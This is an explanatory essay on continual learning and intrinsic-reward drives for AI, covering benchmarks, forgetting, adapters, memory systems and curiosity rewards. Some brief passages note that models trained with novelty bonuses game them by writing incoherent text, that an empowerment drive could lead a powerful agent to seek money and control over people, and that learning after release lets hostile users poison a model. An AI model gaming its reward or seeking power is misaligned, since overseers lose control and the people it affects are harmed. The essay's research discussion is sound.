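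Tests in other professions point more often to weak judgement than to missing experience. *DAYJOB* (2026) is a set of 50 simulated tax cases from Surge AI, a company that sells training data. In one case, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax exemption on up to $250,000 of profit. It didn't mention that she would lose the exemption if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027, because by then she would no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years. The rule is public and applies to every client, so a tax adviser would not need experience at the firm to give this warning.

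Low scores can also result from very hard tasks and from safety filters. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2 on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, and the tasks are very hard, so the scores don't apply to typical office work. The AI companies' safety filters also block some biology and cybersecurity tasks, which lowers the totals for a reason unrelated to ability.

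The two-phase forecast expects fixed weights to matter most in research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computation for experiments, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. Byrnes would expect this result, but so would someone who thinks that models are merely bad at choosing experiments, and a test on a single technique is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

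### Slow adoption or missing ability

Surveys show widespread but shallow use of AI at work. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of the year, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. None of these figures counts jobs, so they cannot show how many people AI has replaced.

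Patel rejects the common industry explanation that impressive models have had modest effects because firms always adopt new technology slowly, which he calls "cope". He borrows Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants find work in a new economy almost at once, and that true AGI could too. Patel adds that an AI worker should be easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes, and copying a proven model avoids the risk of a bad hire. He argues that if models were as capable as people, firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on them. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions a year, and in December 2025 he put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude lower.

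That gap has narrowed quickly. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November. At those rates, the two companies together take in nearly $120 billion a year, or just over 1% of $10 trillion in wages. Customers evidently can adopt AI quickly when it becomes more useful, which supports Patel's view that ability was the main limit. But the models behind this revenue still have fixed weights. Patel had expected revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning, so the first phase seems to have more room to grow than he expected.

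The comparison with immigrants also has a weakness, because it applies to AI that can already do everything a person can, which today's models can't do. A firm that uses them has to decide what they may access, who checks their work and who is responsible when it is wrong. This takes time, even for tasks that a model does well.

Hong and colleagues point out that an output that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the faults. Their explanation doesn't depend on slow managers or missing online learning. Suppose a task takes an employee an hour, checking the model's version takes 20 minutes, and she has to redo half of the versions from scratch. She then spends an average of 50 minutes per task, so the firm saves only ten. If she has to redo only one in ten, it saves 34 minutes. Once the model is reliable enough that nobody has to check its work, the firm saves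 the whole hour. Large improvements in a model can therefore have little effect on profits until it becomes good enough to work alone.

This explanation fits McKinsey's flat profit figure. It also fits a test from the University of California, Berkeley, in which agents completed only about one in four work tasks, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported in July. The need for checking is also the easiest of the three barriers for developers to remove with their present methods, since better judgement and fewer careless mistakes would reduce it in every firm at once. Patel's argument is strongest for the work that would remain, where each employer needs something slightly different and no developer has a reason to train a model for that need.

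## How a model could keep learning while it is used

A model could learn what a particular employer needs if its weights kept changing while it worked there. In principle, developers could do this by continuing to train the model after release. But a network that trains on a stream of new experience tends to lose what it learned earlier, and over time it may also lose the ability to learn. The model would also learn from mistaken and malicious users as readily as from good ones, and every customer would need separate weights.

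### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers call the sudden loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting, and a model with a single weight w is enough to show how it happens. Suppose that the model's error, or loss, is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. Task A needs w = 1 and task B needs w = −1. After training on A, w is 1 and A's loss is 0. If the developer now trains only on B, every step applies the rule

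new w = w − η × 2(w + 1)

where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to −1. After ten steps w is about −0.79, and A's loss has risen to about 3.2. Training ends at w = −1, where A's loss is 4. Task A does not appear anywhere in the rule, so nothing holds w back.

If the developer mixes examples of both tasks, training minimises (w − 1)² + (w + 1)², which equals 2w² + 2. This is lowest at w = 0, where the loss on each task is 1. Performance on A no longer collapses, but the model does neither task well. AI companies do something similar when they mix old training data with new, a method called replay. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, replay usually relied on storing exact past experiences, which seemed impractical as tasks became more numerous and complex.

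A second weight, v, removes the conflict. If task B uses w + v while task A still uses only w, B's loss becomes (w + v + 1)², and setting w = 1 and v = −2 gives zero loss on both tasks. Ordinary training on B, starting from w = 1 and v = 0, instead lowers both weights equally and stops at w = 0 and v = −1, where B's loss is 0 but A's is 1. To protect A completely, the developer has to freeze w and train only v.

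Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) applies this idea to large networks. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, which the software can switch on or off. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe, though it would take far too many notes to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

Larger networks, too, usually forget for reasons other than a shortage of weights. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2025) points out that a network that forgets one task while learning another can typically do well on both if it trains on them together. The paper attributes the forgetting to the learning algorithm, which treats each task as if it were the only one.

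Related concepts interfere with each other most when a language model learns them together. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) took facts about 1,000 real concepts and gave the concepts invented names so that no model could already know them. They then trained language models on each concept together with 100 others. GPT-2 Large gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.76 when the other concepts were the least similar, but 0.58 when they were the most similar. The figures for the newer Qwen3-4B were 0.88 and 0.81. This matters for the two-phase forecast because a new science consists of closely related concepts.

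In the same experiments, learning one kind of knowledge sometimes helped models learn another. Models that first learned which concepts were types of others did 64% better when they went on to learn synonyms and antonyms. In another test, Yao and colleagues trained the models further on a different dataset, and the concepts the models had learned most strongly were also the ones they forgot most. This may be partly because the models had more knowledge of those concepts to lose.

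Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting is in large models. *Transformer* mentions evidence that larger language models may forget more, but *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that scale and pretraining reduce interference and that seemingly lost knowledge is often recoverable. If a little practice restores an old skill, the weights must have kept most of it.

### Worn-out networks, bad data and the cost of separate weights

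Besides forgetting old tasks, a network can become worse at learning new ones, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. *The Plasticity Crisis in Continual Deep Learning* describes a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues, which showed that the problem worsens the longer a deep network trains on one task after another. The *Nature* paper's remedy is to keep resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values. Loss of plasticity matters more for a model that should learn for 20 years than for one that its developers replace every few months.

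Companies also have good reasons to keep users' feedback out of the weights. Transformer notes that if every conversation changed a model, hostile users could easily teach it to be racist, and enough updates from well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. A bad lesson stored among billions of weights is also harder to find and remove than a bad note, which a firm can read and delete. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that the safety tests a model has passed may no longer be valid if it keeps learning after release.

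Separate weights for each customer would solve part of this, since one customer's bad data would not affect another's model. But a model with 300 billion weights takes up about 600 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so full copies for a million customers would need 600 million gigabytes. Adapters are much smaller. For a matrix of 10,000 × 10,000 weights, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 contains 160,000 numbers instead of 100 million, and Transformer estimates that a whole adapter is about the size of a short phone video. An adapter's small size also limits how much it can change the model. Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for customers, argues that remembering takes more resources as the scope of what a model must remember grows, so continual learning will go together with specialisation.

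### Notes and retrieval

The smallest change keeps the weights fixed and gives the model saved notes, summaries or the results of a search through past events.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can make up to 15 queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database is reorganised, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

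To separate learning from general ability, the researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system simply kept the whole history in the context of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its average gain was 25.4%. A gain of this size would raise a score of 40 out of 100 without experience to about 55. Sonnet gained only 18.2% when it kept its own notes instead. With GPT-5.4, a retrieval system called Mem0 gained 20.2%, about the same as the 20.1% for plain context, while an editable playbook called ACE gained 8.6% and cost more than three times as much as either. Elaborate memory systems therefore added little, though they did not always reduce the gain.

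Agents often held on to an early wrong conclusion after feedback contradicted it, and their stored notes could include false generalisations and outdated facts. The agents learned almost nothing in the epidemiology task, although experts had confirmed that the patterns were learnable. Asawa and colleagues did not test methods that change weights. Their longest task had only 90 steps of experience, so the benchmark covers something closer to a day of work than a year.

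Other benchmarks do not fill this gap. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a catalogue of current tests, lists OAKS, in which individual facts change repeatedly, and SkillLearnBench, in which agents use their experience of 20 tasks to write reusable skills. Neither tests an agent over weeks of ordinary work.

Developers could also train models to write better notes. They could have a model finish one task, write notes and use them in a second task, then reward it for success on both. This would be a small extension of current reinforcement learning, and the notes would stay outside the weights, where a firm could keep them private.

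### Periodic fine-tuning

In periodic fine-tuning, the developer collects a batch of experience, in the form of examples or rewarded attempts, uses it to update the model or train an adapter, and puts the new version into use. This is the same process as ordinary training, repeated more often and on a smaller scale.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several methods of continual learning on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Each method trained the model first on using tools, then on questions about company finances, then on biology, with 500 examples of each. The most reliable method was self-distillation, in which the model learns the new material while a second training signal keeps its answers close to those of its previous version. Only this method left the model at or above its original level on all three subjects.

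For comparison, a method called GEPA had the model rewrite its own instructions without changing its weights. It gained almost 40% on the finance questions, then lost nearly all of that gain while adapting to biology. A system that keeps editing its instructions can evidently overwrite old lessons too, even when its weights stay fixed.

Self-distillation did much worse when facts changed. The researchers took Wikipedia at four dates between November 2025 and February 2026 and trained the model on 500 facts that had changed from each date to the next. They also tested it on facts that had stayed the same, scoring how well its answers matched the correct ones from 0 to 1. Under self-distillation, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to about 0.15. The pull towards the model's old answers had protected its skills, but here it interfered with learning the new facts and made the model's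 answers about unchanged facts worse.

Reinforcement learning handled the changed facts best among the methods that update weights, improving by an average of 1.6 points without a comparable loss on the unchanged facts. But it did badly at predicting from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. Luck affects share prices so much that a correct prediction often doesn't reflect good reasoning, so the training may reinforce the wrong habits. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years in this test, though the last results come from very few remaining years.

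An agent's own actions also change what it faces next. In a simulated Gmail account, for example, an agent had to create a label, rename it, and then apply it to a message under the new name. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-weight model never completed a sequence longer than one step. After fine-tuning on successful runs by a stronger agent, it completed 40% of three-step sequences and 6.7% of ten-step ones. However, the model was copying the stronger agent, which is easier than learning from its own failures.

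The tests used one small model that did not write out its reasoning, so they are weak evidence for how these methods rank. But the best method depended on the kind of learning, and that seems likely to hold more widely. An agent that has to acquire a skill, correct an old fact and detect a faint trend may need a different kind of update for each.

Continual training already looks useful for narrower models. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied Bosch data covering 25 product configurations over five years. The machines produced too much data to store in full, and a model trained on a new configuration could forget earlier ones that were still in production. Methods designed to limit forgetting reduced cost indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. The learning spans years,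 but the subject stays the same and engineers decide what the model has to predict.

### Training during inference

A developer can also let the model's weights change while it processes a single input. The text provides the training signal, because the software can compare the model's prediction of each word with the word that actually appears. The software makes a few small updates to the weights, and the model then answers using the adjusted weights.

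In-place test-time training, one of the methods in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, updates a model's weights while it is in use, then resets them before the next input. It caused little forgetting but barely helped. Its scores on changed facts stayed within a few points of the original model's, and it averaged 46.9% on share prices, slightly worse than chance. The reset explains much of this, because it erases what the model learned from one input before the next arrives. Keeping the updates would let learning accumulate but would also bring back the problems of forgetting and bad data.

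### Layers with fast weights

The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly. This division seems to reduce forgetting. Some researchers are building networks with a similar division between fast weights, which change as the network processes text, and slow weights, which change little or not at all.

A simple version stores pairs in a matrix W. Each pair has a key k, which works like an address, and a value v, which the matrix should return for that key:

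new W = W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

Wk is the matrix's current output, and β scales the change. Suppose that W, k and v are single numbers, with W = 2, k = 1, v = 6 and β = 0.5. The matrix returns 2 when it should return 6, so the rule raises W to 4. The rule changes W more when the error is larger, and it would have left W unchanged if W had already been 6.

Google's Titans design puts a small memory network beside a larger frozen model. The memory network changes its own weights when it processes surprising text, and the main model can later draw on what was stored. Transformer describes it as a giant notebook that takes much less computation than a very long context. Because the main model's understanding does not change, Titans is closer to improved memory than to a model that rebuilds its own concepts.

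Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, goes further by giving the network layers that update at a range of speeds. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. However, its largest version had 1.3 billion weights, and Google tested how well it kept memories, not whether it could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". The paper's lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that the method would be enough.

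Liu's main criticism, which applies to most of the field, is that researchers still prepare the data and decide which parts of the network should update and when. He thinks a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experience and work out what problem it was trying to solve. He adds that it becomes hard to tell which learning system caused a mistake when several run at once.

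### Networks that write weight updates

Fine-tuning takes many small steps, but another network can learn to predict where those steps would end. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, built such a network at the company Sakana AI. A document goes in, and a LoRA adapter comes out. For each weight matrix W that the adapter changes, the result is

new W = W + αBA

B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and α is a scaling factor. The language model can then answer questions about the document without having it in context.

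To train the adapter-writing network, the researchers gave the language model a document and a question and recorded its answer. They then removed the document, attached the adapter, and adjusted the adapter-writing network until the language model gave similar answers. After millions of examples, the network could write working adapters for documents it had never seen.

On the reading test SQuAD, the model with an adapter scored 82.5% as high as it did with the document in context. On longer documents from another test, it scored about 86% as high, and producing the adapter took 0.2 seconds. Fine-tuning on 25 generated questions took nearly eight minutes per document and reached about 75%. In a simpler test, the model had to recall a four-digit number hidden in filler text. It was almost always right for texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although the base model can read only 8,000 tokens at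 once and the training texts had at most 256.

The method has since been applied to larger models. *Internalizer* (2026) writes adapters for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. In tests on unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model was given the correct preceding text and predicted the next token correctly 84.9% of the time with an adapter, about 22 percentage points more than without one. This measures recall of the wording rather than understanding. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) tests question answering, including questions that require combining several facts. Its adapters outperformed those of earlier networks, but the model still did better with the full text in context.

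*vSFT* (2026) uses such a network repeatedly. A supervisor comments on an agent's work in ordinary language, and the network turns the comments into changes to the agent's weights. This is very close to what Patel wanted from the models that helped with his podcast.

The training method also limits what the adapter can learn, because Charakorn and colleagues train it to reproduce what the model can already do with the document in its context. If Byrnes is right that a model could not understand linear algebra from a textbook in its context, an adapter that copies the model's answers would reproduce its misunderstandings. Doc-to-LoRA also splits a long document into pieces, processes each one independently and joins the resulting adapters, so what it learns from chapter one cannot help it interpret chapter two. A later system could attach the first chapter's adapter before processing the second,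 which would at least give it the right structure for building one idea on another.

### Learned learning rules

The most radical option is to learn the learning rule itself through training. Irie and colleagues did this with a network whose weight matrix changes with every example it processes. The network uses the fast-weight rule above, but the matrix itself computes the key, the target value and the size of the change. Each update therefore also affects how the network learns from later examples.

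They trained the starting weights on many short histories in which the network sees examples of task A and then of task B. Let p be the probability it gives to the correct answer. The training program minimises

−log p(A, after A) − log p(B, after A and B) − log p(A, after A and B)

The last term, which the one-weight example lacked, penalises the network for doing badly on A after it has moved on to B. Training therefore favours starting weights that lead to a rule that causes less forgetting.

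On a standard test in which a network learns to recognise handwritten digits a few at a time, the learned rule beat hand-designed rules that also kept no old examples. Without the added objective, similar networks still forgot earlier tasks. But all the tests used image classification, and on harder image collections the approach showed limits when compared with methods built on large pretrained models. Training also has to run through whole learning histories, which takes a lot of computation when each history is long.

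Byrnes thinks that searching for learning algorithms takes too much computation. He notes that even ambitious searches choose among options that about 100 bits could specify, far less information than the source code of a learning algorithm contains. Irie and colleagues search a much larger space by adjusting the starting weights with gradient descent, but their tasks are tiny compared with a career or a science.

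### What is in use by late 2026

The AI systems that most people use still learn when their developers train a new version. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, written in 2026, says that no frontier model can learn by changing its weights while in use. The research from October and November is still experimental. *Internalizer*, for example, presents its network as a basis for further work and leaves measuring its benefits in real tasks for later. Companies may have made more progress internally than they have published.

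Customers can already pay for a slower form of learning. Google's Vertex AI platform lets them adapt Gemini models with LoRA, and according to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic probably use similar tools themselves. A person still has to choose the examples and start the training.

Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec, which makes commercial software for industrial cameras, has added a continual-learning feature so that its models can adapt when a factory's production changes. Learning to recognise a new part is much easier to supervise than learning a profession, because a worker can check the results and the system makes only one kind of decision.

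### Byrnes's standard for real learning

None of this would meet the standard Byrnes sets for "real" continual learning in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026). Like AlphaZero or the human brain, a system must be able to become an expert from nothing and discover things nobody has shown it. It must also acquire new ways of understanding the world, each building on earlier ones in an "ever-growing tower".

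When a commenter argued that a model with a good database would meet any reasonable definition of learning, Byrnes imagined Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC. Grog gets a database with all the useful facts from 1,000 textbooks and has to invent a cheaper lidar, a device that measures distance with lasers. He looks up a rule about eye safety and finds that it limits the energy of a pulsed laser, but he doesn't know what a laser, a pulse of light or a nanosecond is. Byrnes thinks Grog would need years of study before the database was useful to him.

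The commenter replied that language models are not like Grog, because they already understand most of what people have written down. Byrnes agreed about existing subjects but said the comparison applies to sciences nobody has invented yet. They can both be right. A bookkeeping agent has all the concepts it needs and lacks only local facts, so a database may serve it well, but the founder of a new field needs concepts that nobody has written down yet.

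Byrnes also does not count Doc-to-LoRA as real learning. Another commenter thought he was doubting whether the models understand anything. If they do, the commenter argued, updating their weights with new discoveries is an ordinary engineering problem, and if they don't, better updates will not help. This argument leaves out a third possibility, that models understand a subject well after long training on it but poorly when it appears only in their context. In that case, the method of updating would matter a great deal.

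No language model using any of these methods appears to have passed a test of Byrnes's standard, and the experiments described here are not really tests of it. They measure whether a system remembers documents, adapts to a database, or learns one subject after another without forgetting the first. The deep Q-network and AlphaZero meet much of the standard within their games, where the program receives a score for its performance and can play millions of times.

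One commenter offered Byrnes a possible counterexample, a network that had learned by imitating another agent's training history and could then improve at new tasks without changing its weights. Byrnes asked whether it had ever discovered a better strategy than any in its training data for the same environment. The commenter eventually agreed that the graph he had cited did not show this, but he still thought the results on unfamiliar tasks might count in the network's favour.

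Part of Byrnes's standard goes beyond what most researchers mean by continual learning, which is that a system adapts to whatever it encounters. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* distinguishes this from open-ended learning, in which a system keeps inventing new challenges for itself. Byrnes's examples of human progress require both, since people chose which questions to pursue and remembered the answers.

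Researchers could test whether a model can build on earlier knowledge before there is a system that chooses its own questions. They could use a book about an invented subject, as proposed for testing frozen models, update the model's weights after every chapter, and compare it with a model that has the whole book in its context. If the updated model kept solving new problems as the chapters accumulated, it would be doing what Byrnes thinks a frozen model can't. If it could recite every chapter but solve only the early problems, it would have gained information but not much understanding.

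### The case for modest changes

Many researchers think AI does not need to meet this standard. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, calls continual learning the "ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a problem researchers find too attractive to leave alone. He expects larger systems to become indistinguishable from human learners without any special method. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes relying on longer contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation.

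Another version of this view accepts that some weights will have to change. A comment on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests fine-tuning a model on carefully selected parts of its own experience and keeping the result in a removable adapter. The biologist in Patel's story could save the slides she had corrected, and the laboratory's software could train an adapter on them overnight. The original weights would stay unchanged, so if the adapter made the model worse or caused it to forget something, she could undo the damage by switching it off.

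The evidence supports this proposal for small, well-defined skills. Adapters take little compute to train, fine-tuning works when the examples are good, and Doc-to-LoRA suggests that simple updates may soon take less than a second. The results for general memory systems are less encouraging. The best one in *Continual Learning Bench* achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. But the models in that test are several generations old, and larger ones may do better with the same methods, as Lambert expects.

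A practical system would probably combine several methods. It could keep prices and names in a database, where they are easy to correct, and store skills in adapters. The developer would still retrain the main model every few months. The system would also need a way to decide which experiences to keep, where to store each one and when to discard it. In most experiments so far, researchers made those decisions in advance.

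## Curiosity and other built-in drives

A system that gathers its own experience needs some basis for preferring one experience to another. In reinforcement learning, designers can provide this by adding a term to the reward:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The task reward depends on an outside goal, such as winning a game or passing software tests. The intrinsic reward is the innate drive, which the system can compute at every step, even when nobody has set a task. The number β determines how much the drive counts, and setting it to 0 removes the drive entirely. When there is no task reward, the drive is the system's only reward.

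### Four kinds of intrinsic reward

Most intrinsic rewards measure prediction error, learning progress, novelty or empowerment. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) traces the first three to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber (1991), Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues (2007), Marc Bellemare and colleagues (2016) and Deepak Pathak and colleagues (2017).

An agent with a prediction-error reward earns more when something surprises it. Its world model gives a probability to each thing it might observe next. If p is the probability of what it then observes,

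intrinsic reward = −log₂ p

The curiosity reward is the world model's prediction error, measured in bits, which is the same error that developers minimise in pretraining. Learning reduces this error, while the agent is rewarded for going where it is still large. Schmidhuber proposed a reward of this kind in a 1991 paper on curiosity and boredom. Pathak's version represents the expected and actual observations as lists of numbers and uses the squared distance between them as the error.

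Learning progress, which Schmidhuber proposed in another paper that year and Oudeyer's group developed for robots, is the improvement in the world model:

intrinsic reward = error before learning − error after learning

Both errors are measured on the same experience. The reward is zero if the model already predicts perfectly or cannot improve.

A novelty reward depends on N(s), the number of times the agent has been in situation s:

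intrinsic reward = 1/√N(s)

The first visit earns a reward of 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Exact images seldom repeat in a video game, so Bellemare and colleagues estimated the number of visits by using a model of earlier images to measure how familiar each new one was.

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures control:

intrinsic reward = max I(A; S′)

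I(A; S′) is the number of bits that the agent's action A reveals about the resulting situation S′, and max selects the way of choosing actions that makes this number largest. In the middle of a room, steps in four directions lead to four different places, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the steps hit a wall and leave the agent where it was, so there are only three outcomes, or about 1.6 bits. An agent with this drive tends to keep its options open. This would be worrying in a very powerful agent, because money and control over people also keep options open.

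### The noisy television

If a maze contains a television that shows a new random digit from 0 to 9 every second, an agent rewarded for prediction error will end up staying in front of it. The agent soon learns the corridors, so they hardly surprise it. But its world model can do no better than give each digit a probability of 1/10, so every digit brings log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of surprise, however long the agent watches. With β = 0.1 per bit, each digit adds 0.33 to the agent's reward, so four digits are worth more than completing a task with a reward of 1.

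An agent rewarded for learning progress will stop watching a television that shows random digits. At first it may learn that all the digits are equally common, but after that its prediction error is 3.3 bits both before and after it learns from each digit, so the reward is 0. If the television repeated the same eight digits in order, the error would start at 3.3 bits and fall almost to 0. The agent would keep watching while the error fell, then move on.

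A novelty reward works if the television shows a single random digit at a time. After 10,000 seconds the agent has seen each digit about 1,000 times, and the reward has fallen to 0.03. But if the screen shows 20 random digits at once, there are 10²⁰ possible screens, so almost every one is new and earns the full reward. The television does not increase the agent's empowerment, even if the agent can change the channel, because the choice of channel does not determine which digits appear.

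Learning progress also has weaknesses. The agent has to distinguish a small real improvement from chance, and it may abandon a subject where early progress is slow. Someone starting linear algebra may make no measurable progress for days, even if the subject proves useful later.

### What curiosity found in video games

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before scoring any points. The original deep Q-network relied on random moves to find its first reward and scored zero. In 2016 Bellemare and colleagues added a novelty bonus to a similar agent, which reached 15 rooms in 50 million frames of play, compared with two rooms without the bonus.

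Two years later, Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI used a bonus called random network distillation. One network learns to predict the output of another, which has fixed random weights. The bonus is the prediction error, which is larger for unfamiliar images. The agent beat the average human score in *Montezuma's Revenge* without having seen anyone play, and it occasionally completed the first level.

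Pathak and colleagues removed the task reward. In *Super Mario Bros.*, their agent learned to cross more than 30% of the first level just by seeking prediction errors. It then got stuck at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. Falling in ended the game, so the agent never saw anything on the far side that could have attracted it. Curiosity helps most when an agent can reach something new by chance in a few steps.

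Burda, Pathak and others also built the noisy television in a simulated maze with a goal, and gave the agent a button to change the channel. Pathak's method ignores changes that the agent does not cause, such as leaves moving in the wind, but here the agent caused the changes. The agents learned drastically more slowly, although with more training they sometimes learned to reach the goal reliably. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with random network distillation often collected all the rewards it had learned to get, then kept playing near dangerous objects such as the moving skulls.

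These agents could restart a game as often as they liked and play for millions of frames. The experiments show that agents with an intrinsic reward can find things that agents with only a task reward miss, but they provide little evidence about how a drive would operate over years in a world where mistakes are permanent.

### Exploration bonuses for language models

Pretraining gives a language model an advantage over an Atari agent by teaching it which actions are sensible. But reinforcement learning tends to strengthen the first approach that works, and the model then tries fewer alternatives. Several groups have used curiosity bonuses to prevent this.

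*CDE* (2025) rewards a model for answers that it rates as improbable, and when several internal estimates of the expected reward disagree. This raised scores on the AIME mathematics contest by about three points. *Count Counts* (2025) rewards novelty, which is hard to measure by counting repeats because no two chains of reasoning are identical. Instead, a small network learns to predict random coin flips (+1 or −1) that the software generates anew for each chain. If the model has produced N similar chains, the network's best prediction is the average of their flips, which typically has a size of 1/√N. The size of the network's output can therefore serve as the novelty reward.

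Deciding what should count as new is harder. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a model can raise some novelty scores by writing incoherent text. This is the noisy television problem again, since nonsense is always surprising. *ExTra* (2026) therefore gives its bonus only to correct solutions that differ from earlier ones. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) does the same, and measures surprise with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so the standard stays constant as the model changes. On a set of hard olympiad problems, the rate of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts rose from 23% to 36% with the bonus, and to 29% with the same training without it.

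Other experiments found no benefit. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026), novelty bonuses of every size tested made a model less accurate in mathematics, although the loss did not carry over to a second model trained on its output. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a question-answering agent a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of sources that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. The agent learned to solve four new problems but could no longer solve three that the original model could. Training on correct answers alone worked better. The original model already tried at least 40 different sequences of searches per problem, so the bonus could add little.

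Exploration bonuses help train models for some tasks, but language models can often improve without them. These bonuses also differ from the drives in the two-phase forecast because developers apply them only during training. Once a developer releases a model with fixed weights, the model gets no reward for exploring, though it may keep exploratory habits. A lasting drive has to keep changing the weights or guide what the system does next. This is one reason forecasters pair drives with online learning.

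A harness can imitate part of this without changing the model's weights. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), when a phone agent is uncertain about an unfamiliar app, it looks for outside information and saves what it finds on a reference card. This rule makes the agent look for knowledge it lacks, but only to help with a task.

### Models that set their own problems

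In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the same language model proposes problems and solves them, and an outside program checks the answers. The reward for proposing depends on m, the fraction of attempts that succeed:

proposer's reward = 1 − m, or 0 if every attempt fails

A problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts scores 0.75, while a trivial or impossible problem scores zero. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) starts with only a topic, such as algebra word problems, and treats the most common answer as correct. Its model improved at three-digit multiplication, algebra and programming without prepared training problems. However, if most attempts contain the same mistake, this method reinforces it.

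Both methods assume that a model can learn from moderately difficult problems, which is not always true. A model asked to guess coin flips would be right half the time however long it trained, so under the first formula the question would keep earning 0.5 without teaching the model anything. Problems with fixed answers avoid this, but a system that explores the real world would encounter a lot of randomness.

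Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, faced the same difficulty when they tried to do without human data altogether. They started with two untrained networks. The generator writes short computer programs, and the learner tries to predict the bytes that these programs output. The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but it could have made its output as hard as it liked by adding random bytes. They chose a measure of learning progress instead. In simplified form,

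reward = |g · Δ|

The gradient g describes how the learner's weights would have to change to predict the new output better, and Δ describes how they have changed since halfway through the training so far. If the learner has mastered the output, g is close to zero. If the output is random, g points in a direction unrelated to Δ, and their product is small. The reward is large only when the output contains more of something the learner has already shown it can learn. Because Δ covers half of the training so far, slow progress also counts.

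The learner never trained on natural data, yet its predictions of real text, images, speech and music improved steadily with more computation. Random programs from a fixed distribution produced much slower improvement. Cowsik and colleagues did use real text and DNA to choose some training settings, so human choices still had some influence. The study supports Silver's hope of training systems without human data, but it mainly measures next-byte prediction, which is far from useful work.

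### Exploring without a curiosity reward

If a model explores well whenever a task requires it, it may not need a separate drive to explore. ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of this because its games come without instructions. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all of the games, while frontier models scored below 1% in March.

Scores rose quickly, according to *Results* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 reached 99.95% on 2 September. In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. Some smaller models are still far behind, such as Inkling 2 Small, which scored 2.6% in November.

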